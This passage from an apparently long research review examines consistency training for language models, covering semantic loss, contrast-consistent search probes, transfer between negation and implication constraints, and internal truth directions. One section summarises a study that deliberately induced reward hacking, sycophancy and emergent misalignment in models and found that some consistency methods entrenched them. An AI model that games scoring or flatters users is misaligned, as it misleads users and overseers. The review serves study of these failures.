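The push towards certainty is sometimes useful. On MNIST, for example, training on the 100 labels usually led Xu and colleagues' network to give the right digit a slightly higher probability than the others, and the loss then widened that gap. The push does harm when the evidence leaves the answer open. If a language model has no evidence about whether a statement is true, it might give both the statement and its negation a probability of 0.5. The semantic loss for that answer is 0.69, and a confident guess would lower it.

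### Replies, and methods without the assumption

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the bias on missing negative examples, which are inputs that break the constraint. Training should minimise −log(1 − P) on these inputs, instead of −log P. They argue that van Krieken and colleagues used a "truncated" loss that includes only the −log P term.

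The experiment used images of handwritten digits, where a 1 stood for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off. One network classified the red lamp and another the green. The 3,200 training examples stated only whether each pair obeyed the traffic-light rule. With negative examples (pairs that broke the rule), both networks learned to recognise the digits and gave the correct combination a high probability in all four cases. Without negative examples, the networks predicted "both off" for every input, including pairs in which both lamps were on.

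A third version replaced the two independent outputs with a joint distribution over the four combinations. It was more expressive but did worse. The network assigned most of the probability to the same one of the three valid combinations for every valid input. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires relate this to a "winner-take-all" theorem that Zombori and colleagues proved for a single-layer network. Under this theorem, each training step increases the probability of the more probable valid answers relative to the less probable ones.

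This experiment shows that a network with independent outputs can learn, and that one with a joint distribution may learn less. It doesn't test whether independent outputs can express uncertainty, since every digit image has one clear answer. The remedy also needs inputs that break the rule. A traffic light can malfunction, but an albatross can't be a bird without being an animal, and a statement can't have the same truth value as its negation. For constraints that always hold, only the positive half is available. Xu and colleagues defined the semantic loss in that form, although they added it to an ordinary loss on labels. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires rightly point out that the analysis of the loss in isolation doesn't carry over directly to that setting.

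Their other reply is that some logic programming languages can build any distribution out of independent choices, provided the program may introduce new variables. For "exactly one of A and B", a single variable C is enough, with A true when C is true and B true when C is false. A probability of 0.5 for C then represents "one of them, unsure which" with zero loss. But someone has to rewrite the problem this way. A language model that answers separate questions about A and B provides two probabilities, and the semantic loss has to use them.

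Several newer methods relax the assumption, including the semantic probabilistic layer that Bortolotti and colleagues tested. With a = b = 0.5, the layer's rescaling raises "A only" and "B only" from 0.25 to 0.5 each, which is the distribution that the semantic loss excludes. The layer can do this because its training loss uses the probability of the correct label after rescaling, not the probability that the constraint holds.

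Other methods combine several independent predictions. For example, averaging a prediction that is certain of "A only" with one that is certain of "B only" expresses uncertainty between the two. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that combining two such predictions is enough to connect all the minima, but the number needed to mix freely among all valid outputs can grow exponentially with the number of statements. A method called BEARS similarly trains an ensemble of networks and encourages them to differ, so that their disagreement reveals possible shortcuts. The pseudo-semantic loss also drops the independence assumption, but it relies on an approximation.

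### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied a negation constraint to a probe instead of to the language model. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), aims to find out what a model's activations encode about truth without using any labels. Each question appears in two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe receives the model's activations for each text and outputs p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second, each meant as the probability that the text is true. The loss is

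L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Unlike the semantic loss, it is zero even when both are 0.5, so the second term is needed to penalise uncertain predictions. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Before training, the method subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

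Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged, so a researcher still has to decide which of the two groups of answers is true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the problem is much broader. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "river", a probe can output 1 and 0 when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

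| Question | True answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Nile a river? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Lima a river? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Lima in Peru? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Lima in Norway? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The outputs always add up to 1, and each is either 0 or 1, so the loss is zero on every question. Yet the prediction depends only on the word "river". A probe that tracked truth perfectly could not have a lower loss, and the same construction works for any other property.

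One reply is that the proof allows arbitrary functions, whereas CCS normally uses a linear probe. To reproduce the table, such a probe would need a direction in the activations that combines the presence of "river" with the choice of "Yes" or "No", and there may be few such directions. If truth is one of the few properties that activations encode as such a direction, the probe has a good chance of finding it. Burns and colleagues have some evidence for this, since their probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

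Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS as people use it. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the probe often learned to predict the word instead of the answer. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, reduced this effect by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This doesn't help when the activations also encode another person's beliefs, which satisfy the negation constraint just as well as the model's own beliefs do. Whether CCS finds truth depends on which features are prominent in the activations, because any of them can produce a low loss.

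### When consistency training entrenches existing behaviour

The same problem matters more when the training changes the model itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to behave badly in known ways, then applied seven consistency methods that use no correct labels. In some methods, the model trains on its most confident answer out of three or on its own revised draft. In another, activation consistency training, it learns to produce similar activations for a prompt with and without a misleading cue.

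They induced four kinds of behaviour. Reward hacking exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, here on data such as risky financial advice. Sycophancy is confirming a user's wrong answer. Reliance on spurious correlations means using irrelevant cues, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. The table's last column gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the behaviour occurred after activation consistency training.

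| Induced behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer | Activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. A sycophantic model validates and praises the user in much the same way each time, so its answers already agree and the training reinforces them. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to raise a count. The training answers generated by a smaller and a larger model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

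Part of the effect has little to do with consistency. When the models simply trained on one of their own answers per prompt, with no selection or revision, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, but it rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its drafts. The selection and revision steps therefore seem to increase sycophancy. However, choosing answers with a separate reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so the model's agreement with itself may not be necessary for either change.

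The results also depend on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work had found that activation consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the discrepancy to those experiments' use of ordinary models, which mostly did not give sycophantic answers when the prompt had no misleading cue. The same method can therefore strengthen good or bad behaviour, depending on what the model does before training.

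None of the seven methods uses a logical formula, and the bad behaviour was artificial, so the results apply only by analogy to the losses for negation, implication and paraphrase. But any method that takes its training target from the model's own answers, such as the majority-answer training of Hejabi and colleagues, carries a similar risk.

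## Whether the gains reach constraints and facts that were not trained

A consistency loss trains a model on particular statements, wordings and logical rules. A test can differ from this training material in four ways, and a model that passes one kind of test may fail another.

| Transfer to | Training | Test | A way to pass without learning more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entities | "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" | the same rule for a sparrow | copy the answers for the albatross |
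| New wordings | answers "yes" and "no" | answers "right" and "wrong" | map the new answer words onto the old ones |
| New rules of the same type | implications about animals and plants | "if the ice melts, it changes phase" | affirm almost everything |
| New types of constraint | implications | negations | affirm every plain statement and deny every negated one |

If a model answers questions about sparrows by copying its answers about the albatross, it hasn't used the rule, so its success with sparrows is no evidence that it would reason correctly about melting ice. Even a model that applied every implication correctly could fail on negation, because implications between plain statements give it no practice with the word "not". Elazar and colleagues found that training BERT on paraphrases helped somewhat with relations it had not trained on, but their experiment involved only one type of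 constraint.

### Training on one constraint and testing on another

Calanzone and colleagues trained separate versions of LLaMa-2 7b on negation, on factual implication and on the two combined, then tested each version on all three constraints. The table shows F1 on facts and three kinds of self-consistency for 85 entities absent from the training data, averaged over four pairs of answer words. Reverse implication is the contrapositive, expressed in negated sentences.

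| Trained on | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Factual implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Training on implications alone made the model almost perfectly consistent on implications but almost completely inconsistent on negations. Training on negation alone raised negation consistency from 0.34 to 0.48 but lowered implication self-consistency from 0.45 to 0.14.

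Even the 0.48 is slightly below chance, because two coin flips satisfy the negation constraint half the time. Richardson and colleagues correct for chance in their own tests by subtracting the chance rate from a score and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. The same correction gives −0.04 for the version trained on negation, −0.98 for the one trained on implications and 0.64 for the combined one.

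The implication-trained version must have distinguished true facts from false ones, because BeliefBank contains both and a model that gave them all the same answer could not reach an F1 of 0.98. Always answering "true" or always answering "false" could produce lopsided scores like these, but not this version's. Its negation score of 0.01 means that it gave a statement and its negation the same answer in about 99% of pairs. If it judged nearly all plain statements correctly, it must have judged nearly all negated ones wrongly, as though the "not" were missing. This inference from the two scores is plausible because training on the factual implication never shows the model a negated sentence.

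A fixed habit explains the negation-trained version's scores well. Its implication score of 0.14 is the average of 0.28 with "true"/"false", 0.28 with "yes"/"no", and zero with both "correct"/"incorrect" and "right"/"wrong". The first two scores were 0.30 and 0.29 before training, so training hardly changed implication self-consistency with those words. The zeros may not measure contradiction, because this version affirmed no true statements with the last two pairs. If it affirmed no antecedents either, the score is zero divided by zero.

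With "true"/"false" and "yes"/"no", the negation-trained version's habit was probably to affirm plain statements and deny negated ones, which is the trivial solution for negation. The evidence comes partly from the paper's other implication score, which takes the antecedent from the knowledge base. Some rules require a denial, such as "if it is an animal, it is not a virus". With "right"/"wrong", where the model seems to have affirmed nothing, it scored 0.35, so about 35% of the applicable rules must require a denial. A model that affirmed everything would then score about 0.65. The negation-trained version scored 0.64 with "true"/"false" and 0.65 with "yes"/"no", and with those words it also nearly always gave a statement and its negation opposite answers.

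Calanzone and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they read the table more favourably. They expect some losses when a model is trained for several objectives, but write that "the great majority are cases of positive transfer". They say that training on negation improved every score except implication self-consistency and raised factuality by 19%, but their table shows factuality falling from 0.27 to 0.22. Of the eight scores that cover either constraints a version was not trained on or the negation-trained version's factuality, five rose, and four of those five concern reverse implication.

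The reverse scores deserve little weight. The formula printed in the paper penalizes a model for affirming "not A" after the knowledge base has established "not B", although the contrapositive requires that answer. This could be a misprint, but the scores are puzzling under either reading. The negation-trained version seems to have affirmed hardly any negated statements with either pair of answer words, yet its reverse score is 0.00 with "yes"/"no" and 1.00 with "right"/"wrong".

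The combined version did well on everything, but it trained on both implication and negation, so its success isn't transfer to a new type of constraint. The contrapositive wasn't new either, because it follows from those two constraints. If A implies B, and exactly one of each statement and its negation is true, then "not B" implies "not A". Compared with training on implications alone, the combined training lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.75 and implication self-consistency from 0.99 to 0.76. These results support general transfer less well than they support the advice Calanzone and colleagues give practitioners, which is to train on the constraints that matter for their task and to combine all of them when in doubt.

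### New answer words

Training on negation alone worked with only two of the four pairs of answer words. Training on implication or on the combined constraint worked with all four, and the implication-trained model had an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 for every pair. A model that can tell true statements from false ones only needs to identify which new word means "true".

### New entities and sub-categories

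The gains carried over to new entities with fairly small losses. Between the seven training entities and the 85 new ones, the combined version's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.75, its implication self-consistency from 0.84 to 0.76, and its negation consistency from 0.85 to 0.82. Negation consistency fell least, which makes sense because handling "not" requires no knowledge of the entity. Macaw, trained on antecedent facts and rules, still drew the right consequences from the facts it affirmed, staying consistent on 99% of the implications tested. But it was wrong more often about which facts to affirm, and its F1 on antecedents dropped from 0.98 to 0.79.

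In the 2024 version of the work, Calanzone and colleagues took the results on new entities as a sign that a logical structure learned on a few entities can generalise, although resemblance between the entities could also explain them. The later paper tests inheritance more directly, using ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge. LLaMa-2 7b was trained on 1,227 constraints about humans, dogs, cats, mammals, cars and boats. It was then tested on 432 sub-categories of these six, but only on properties that a sub-category shares with its parent.

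| LLaMa-2 7b | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Untrained, two examples in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Combined constraint | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

F1 rose substantially. Negation consistency also rose, but the trained model still contradicted itself on 58% of the pairs, compared with 18% on BeliefBank. When the answer words were "yes" and "no", putting two examples in the prompt worked slightly better on negation than training did (0.48 against 0.41).

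Reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59, which Calanzone and colleagues do not discuss. The fall may not be a real loss. On BeliefBank, the untrained model scored 0.97 on reverse implication with the answer words "right" and "wrong", but its F1 was 0.03, so it affirmed almost no true statements. A model can evidently score high on reverse implication while affirming very little, and the untrained model's F1 was also low on ConceptNet. Training may have lowered the score partly by making the model more likely to answer "yes".

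The ConceptNet result is limited evidence about rule-following because of the facts tested. If a poodle shares every tested property with its parent category, dog, a model can answer correctly by treating it as a dog in all respects. Only exceptions, such as a breed of dog that can't bark, could show whether the model follows rules or relies on resemblance, and the test didn't include any.

### New rules, in chains

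BeliefBank has the same general rules in training and testing. To try new rules, Calanzone and colleagues tested the models trained on BeliefBank, without further training, on EntailmentBank, a dataset of small proofs about school science. In one proof, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" give "the ice undergoes a phase change". Adding "phase changes do not change mass" gives "the mass of the ice will not change". The test set has 302 proofs with 805 steps in total.

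A model violates a step if it affirms all its premises but not its conclusion. Consistency is the share of all steps the model does not violate, averaged here over the answer words "true"/"false" and "yes"/"no". Depth is the number of proof levels included.

| Trained on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
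| Factual implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Combined | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The implication-trained version violated almost no steps at any depth. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that training on a set of constraints lets a model generalise to unseen constraints of the same type. The test can't support that conclusion, because every statement in it is true. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 1.00 without connecting any premise to any conclusion. This version answered "yes" to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and "true" to 2,441. Its answers may reflect scientific knowledge, since it could distinguish true from false statements on BeliefBank, or it may have affirmed any unfamiliar sentence. The test would need to include false statements to distinguish between these explanations.

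The problem is clear in the negation-trained version, whose score of 0.51 in the table is the average of two extremes. With "yes"/"no", it answered "yes" to 2,538 statements and scored 0.99 at every depth, although nothing in its training concerned implications. With "true"/"false", it gave 1,695 invalid answers and scored between 0.03 and 0.05.

The combined version, which had the best overall results on BeliefBank, beat the untrained model only from depth 3 onwards. With "true"/"false" answers, it scored lower than the untrained model from depth 2 onwards, with 0.74 against 0.80 at depth 5. It also answered "false" to two thirds (1,756) of the true statements. These denials make the score harder to interpret, because a step with a denied premise counts as consistent. The score is therefore 1 minus a global violation rate, and a conditional rate would be more informative here.

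A model could also score better because the test facts resemble its training facts. To estimate the overlap, Calanzone and colleagues turned every fact into a vector using LLaMa-2 7b and looked for the closest match in the other dataset. Of the BeliefBank facts, 41% had a match with a similarity above 0.80 (the maximum is 1), 22% above 0.85 and 2% above 0.90. Near-copies are therefore rare, but vector similarity is as uncertain a measure of overlap here as it was for the entities.

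### From symmetry to transitivity

In a more encouraging case of transfer between types of constraint, Li and colleagues found that BERT models trained only on the symmetry of contradictions also broke the transitivity rules less often. The table gives conditional violation rates for transitivity by the share of labelled data used. Only the models in the last column were trained on transitivity.

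| Labels used | Labels only | + symmetry on mirrored examples | + symmetry on caption pairs | + transitivity on caption triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 9.1% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 15.2% | 11.6% | 6.3% | 4.2% |

With all the labels, symmetry training cut the rate of transitivity violations from 15.2% to 6.3%. This was most of the reduction achieved by training on transitivity itself, which lowered the rate to 4.2%. With 1% of the labels, adding the transitivity loss slightly increased transitivity violations, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

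They also noticed that the models trained on mirrored examples broke transitivity more often as the labelled data grew. They suggest that the labelled sentences and the test captions differ in vocabulary, and that training on one constraint may not always benefit another when the vocabulary isn't shared. The drop in violations after adding caption pairs, which come from the same source as the test sentences, fits this explanation. But the rate also rose for the models trained on labels alone, from 12.8% to 15.2%, and mirrored examples lowered it by a fifth to three tenths at every size. More labelled data therefore seems to have hurt transitivity on captions with or without the symmetry loss. The effect of the caption pairs is hard to compare across rows because the weight on their loss grew from 0.00001 with 1% of the labels to 0.1 with all of them.

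Some of the apparent transfer may also come from BERT predicting "neutral" more often after training with the consistency losses. The two transitivity rules that begin with "neutral" had the lowest violation rates from the start, so if they make up more of the cases, the overall rate falls even if BERT follows no single rule any better. For the model trained on all the losses, a rough calculation from the rates for single rules suggests that this shift alone would have lowered the overall rate from about 15% to about 11%. Li and colleagues don't give rates for single rules after symmetry training alone, so we can't tell how much of the apparent transfer comes from this shift.

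### Larger models and recent tests

With larger models, researchers have mostly tested transfer indirectly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used a prompt as a stand-in for training, instructing GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to write out the opposite of a question and answer both together. Negation violations fell for both models, and GPT-4 came close to passing the negation test. But the paper treats the experiment as a small piece of evidence that improving one consistency check does not necessarily improve the others. Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so training could still have a different effect.

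Gains from fine-tuning don't always transfer to new datasets, even within one type of constraint. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trained Llama models on paraphrased questions from the TruthfulQA dataset and measured their consistency on three others. The gains from LoRA hardly transferred. On the new datasets, Llama 2 7B Chat became slightly less consistent and Llama 3 8B Instruct slightly more. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, markedly improved consistency on those datasets. The LoRA models had little gain to transfer, because they had improved only modestly on TruthfulQA itself. For Llama 2, the share of answer pairs judged to entail each other rose from 0.218 to 0.265.

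*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports a similar problem with judge models, which decide whether a case complies with a set of rules. A judge's verdict on the whole set should be consistent with its verdicts on each rule. In preliminary experiments, supervised fine-tuning on consistent examples generalised poorly to held-out scenarios, and such examples were hard to generate because the models were often inconsistent. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that agreed with the untrained model's own answers about each rule. Since those answers can be wrong, the reward encourages self-consistency but not necessarily a correct reading of the rules.

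Training models to answer logic problems correctly also generalizes unevenly. *SATQuest* (2025) rewarded models for solving problems in which a set of logical conditions must hold, with no reward for consistency. The gains extended to larger problems than those in training. Training on MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, transferred better to a related satisfiability task than the reverse. Gains from training on mathematical notation transferred poorly to tests that presented the same kind of problem as a story or in a standard file format.

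For current reasoning models, the closest evidence comes from Gu and Chen, who did no training but varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. High reasoning effort raised its consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94% of question families, and on conditional fallacies from 84% to 98%. But consistency collapsed on questions about "all" and "some", which cancelled these gains. A benchmark without those questions would have shown consistency rising from 85.7% to 97.7%.

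## Whether internal representations become consistent or only the answers

A model trained only on implications can contradict itself on almost every negation, which suggests that its answers don't all depend on a single internal representation of each fact. But this evidence comes only from the model's answers, and networks can compute the same consistent answers in very different ways.

### Two ways to satisfy the same loss

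According to the late-correction argument, training can satisfy a consistency loss by adjusting only the last few layers, because the loss depends only on outputs. In an invented example, a network's middle layers compute two numbers, f and n, for each question. f is +2 if the network has stored the statement without "not" as true and −2 if it has stored it as false. n is 1 if the question contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Before consistency training, the last layers answer "yes" whenever f is positive, so the "not" has no effect. The last two columns show the answers if the last layers instead use the sign of 2 − 4n or the sign of f × (1 − 2n).

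| Question | f | n | Before training | 2 − 4n | f × (1 − 2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an albatross a bird? | +2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Is an albatross not a bird? | +2 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Is an albatross a fish? | −2 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Is an albatross not a fish? | −2 | 1 | no | no | yes |

Both new formulas remove every negation violation without changing f or n. The formula 2 − 4n is the trivial solution, since it doesn't depend on the facts. The formula f × (1 − 2n) gets all four answers right, but it multiplies two numbers. A single linear layer can't do that, so the correction would need more than the last step. A late correction can therefore be a real improvement if the earlier layers already contain the right information.

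The argument that consistency losses produce shared internal representations rests on the number of constraints they impose. ParaRel, the paraphrase collection of Elazar and colleagues, averages almost nine patterns per relation, and nine phrasings form 36 pairs that must agree. Each phrasing can also be negated, and each fact has consequences with phrasings of their own. A network could correct all these answers one by one, or it could map every phrasing to one internal value and compute all the answers from it. The shared value would satisfy the constraints together and extend to a tenth phrasing. If training favours simpler solutions, many overlapping constraints should make the network more likely to learn the shared value.

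This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Gradient descent takes small steps from the existing parameters and doesn't search for the most economical network. An economical solution also doesn't always require changes to earlier layers, since the short rule f × (1 − 2n) corrects the negation of every fact.

Two networks can behave the same way while their internal representations differ. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 paired experiments on classifiers that had different training histories but were trained on the same data at the end. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations stayed measurably different even after 50,000 further updates. Probes trained on plenty of data still performed almost equally well on both networks. Two networks can therefore encode the same information in different forms, and a simple comparison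 of activations could wrongly suggest that they encode different information.

### "Beliefs" that researchers read from answers

Papers often describe a model's beliefs or internal states when they have measured only its outputs. In the guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, the "internal belief state" is the model's answer to a side question about which option it has chosen. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that their medical model has "more stable internal representations" because its preference for "yes" over "no" varies less between phrasings, but this preference is also an output.

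The meaning of "internal consistency" also varies. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song et al., 2024) uses the term for agreement at three levels: the text of a model's responses, its choice of tokens, and its hidden activations. Only the third fits the definition used here.

### Four tests

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
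|---|---|---|
| Compare the activations for paraphrases | wording has little effect on that layer | whether the layer encodes the fact, since it may treat all inputs alike |
| Read truth values with a probe and check them against negation and implication | the activations contain consistent information about truth | whether the model uses that information |
| Change the activations for one statement and ask about a statement it implies | the second answer depends on the activations for the first | whether this holds for other facts |
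| Teach a new fact and ask about its untrained consequences | the model connects the fact with what it already knows | where the connection lies, since the test reads only answers |

The result of the probe test depends on how the researcher trains the probe. A flexible probe trained on both plain and negated statements could learn to compute f × (1 − 2n) itself, so its predictions would be consistent even if the network never combined f and n. In a stricter design, the researcher trains the probe only on plain statements and tests it on negated ones.

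*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study what a model retains of rules that fine-tuning removes. It trains the probe only on sequences that follow the remaining rules and tests it on sequences that use a removed one. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the removed rules, and in the same way as the remaining ones.

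### Paraphrases in BERT's last layer

Elazar and colleagues compared activations across paraphrases in several pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They filled each ParaRel pattern with a subject, such as a country in patterns about capitals, and recorded the last layer's activations at the blank. If these activations mainly encoded the fact, those for one country should lie close together across patterns. In a two-dimensional plot for the larger BERT, most points were instead grouped by sentence pattern, although the model was 92% consistent on the relation plotted.

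A program sorted the activations into as many clusters as there were patterns, and then into as many as there were subjects. The clusters matched the patterns better than the subjects. Clustering quality had almost no correlation with a model's consistency on a relation, except in a version of BERT with a different masking method, where the correlation was about 0.4.

Near-zero correlation is less strange than it seems. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, one for the answer and one for the wording.

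| Sentence | Answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| *Homeland* premiered on … | 1 | 10 |
| *Homeland* originally aired on … | 1 | −10 |
| *Seinfeld* premiered on … | −1 | 10 |
| *Seinfeld* originally aired on … | −1 | −10 |

The activations for the two sentences about *Homeland* are 20 apart, while those for the two sentences with "premiered" are only 2 apart, so a clustering program would group the sentences by wording. But an output layer that reads only the first number would still answer with perfect consistency. Elazar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that distances between activations mostly reflect features of the sentence that don't affect the prediction. The similarity of whole activations is therefore a poor test of internal consistency unless the researcher first isolates the part that the network uses.

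They ran this analysis on pretrained models, before training BERT with their paraphrase loss. It shows that consistent answers don't require similar activations overall, but it doesn't show what the loss changed inside BERT.

### Truth directions under negation, "and" and "or"

Many studies find that a linear probe on a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe defines a truth direction, along which the activations of true statements lie further than those of false ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this direction still separates true from false when statements are negated. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Unlike the probes in contrast-consistent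 search, these were trained on labels with no negation constraint in the loss, so any consistency must come from the activations.

Bao and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. They counted any score above 0.5, the level expected by chance, as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negation |
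|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the kind of probe hardly mattered except in the smallest models. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. They also tested the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the pretrained model, so the truth direction was not an artifact of the probes.

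On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though scores for "or" were clearly lower on three topics. These tests do not show whether the probes work on implications.

The AUROC threshold of 0.5 is very lenient, and even a perfect AUROC would not establish internal consistency. Suppose a probe gives "an albatross is a bird" a score of 0.9 and its negation 0.6, and gives "an albatross is a fish" 0.4 and its negation 0.8. The true negation scores higher than the false one, so the AUROC on the negated statements is 1. But if scores above 0.5 count as true, the probe marks an albatross as both a bird and not a bird. To measure internal consistency, researchers would have to check each statement against its negation and count the violations, as they would with answers.

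Training can change a model's answers a great deal while leaving its truth direction almost unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. For each model, the truth direction was computed as the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones. The directions were very similar before and after training. Probes trained on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B also worked on its instruction-tuned version, with accuracies from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above those of probes trained on that version.

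Du and colleagues used the same method to compute a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Because the method could detect this change in the refusal direction, the stability of the truth direction is unlikely to be an artefact.

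Instruction training has no consistency loss, so this result shows only what happens without one. The stable truth direction also isn't necessarily consistent. If a pretrained model's truth direction fails under negation, training that preserves the direction would preserve the failure too.

### Changing one activation to see what else changes

An intervention can show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the truth direction in a model's activations for a statement and measured how far the answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.61 and 0.83 across six topics. The pretrained model's direction worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version, with scores from 0.66 to 0.90.

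So the truth direction affects answers, but Du and colleagues measured the answer to the same statement whose activations they altered. To test internal consistency, a researcher could put "an albatross is a bird" in the prompt, reverse the truth direction only at that sentence, and then ask whether an albatross is an animal. Changing the activations throughout the prompt would not test consistency, because it could make the model answer "false" to any question, whether or not the model connects the two statements.

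Sadanandan and Behzadan studied why rephrasing a question changes MedGemma's answers. They analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At layer 17, one feature had the value 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?". Subtracting this difference from the activations for the second question changed the answer back from "no" to "yes". It reversed 28% of the shift toward "no", compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features.

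This is a single case, and its interpretation is uncertain. On another image, the feature was strongly active for questions about whether a finding was present (average activation 344.5) and inactive for questions about ruling it out. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore suggest that the feature distinguishes these two kinds of question. But both questions about fluid ask whether it is present, so the distinction doesn't explain why the feature's activation differed so much between them.

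### Where training removes the sensitivity

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether a feature at layer 17 means that training should target the layers around it. They added trainable LoRA matrices to different groups of layers, using the same loss each time. The table gives the average difference between phrasings in the preference for "yes" over "no" on validation questions.

| Layers trained | Average difference | Changed answers |
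|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | some |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | none |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | none |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | none |

The last row directly supports the late-correction argument. Training only layers 25 to 33 can't change what the network computes before layer 25, so the feature at layer 17 must have kept the same values. Yet after this training, the phrasing no longer changed any validation answer. A network can therefore learn to give the same "yes" or "no" to paraphrases while most of its layers process them exactly as before.

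Training the late layers corrected the sensitivity less completely than training the early layers, even though the late layers had the most trainable parameters (7.9 million, compared with 4.8 million for the early layers). Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that early changes prevent the sensitivity from developing, while later ones have to repair it, a hypothesis they infer from the outputs. The absence of changed answers may also be specific to the validation questions, since the version with trained middle layers still changed a few answers on the test questions.

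These results show that the loss doesn't determine which layers change, but they don't show which layers will change most when training can update every layer.

### Teaching a fact and asking about its consequences

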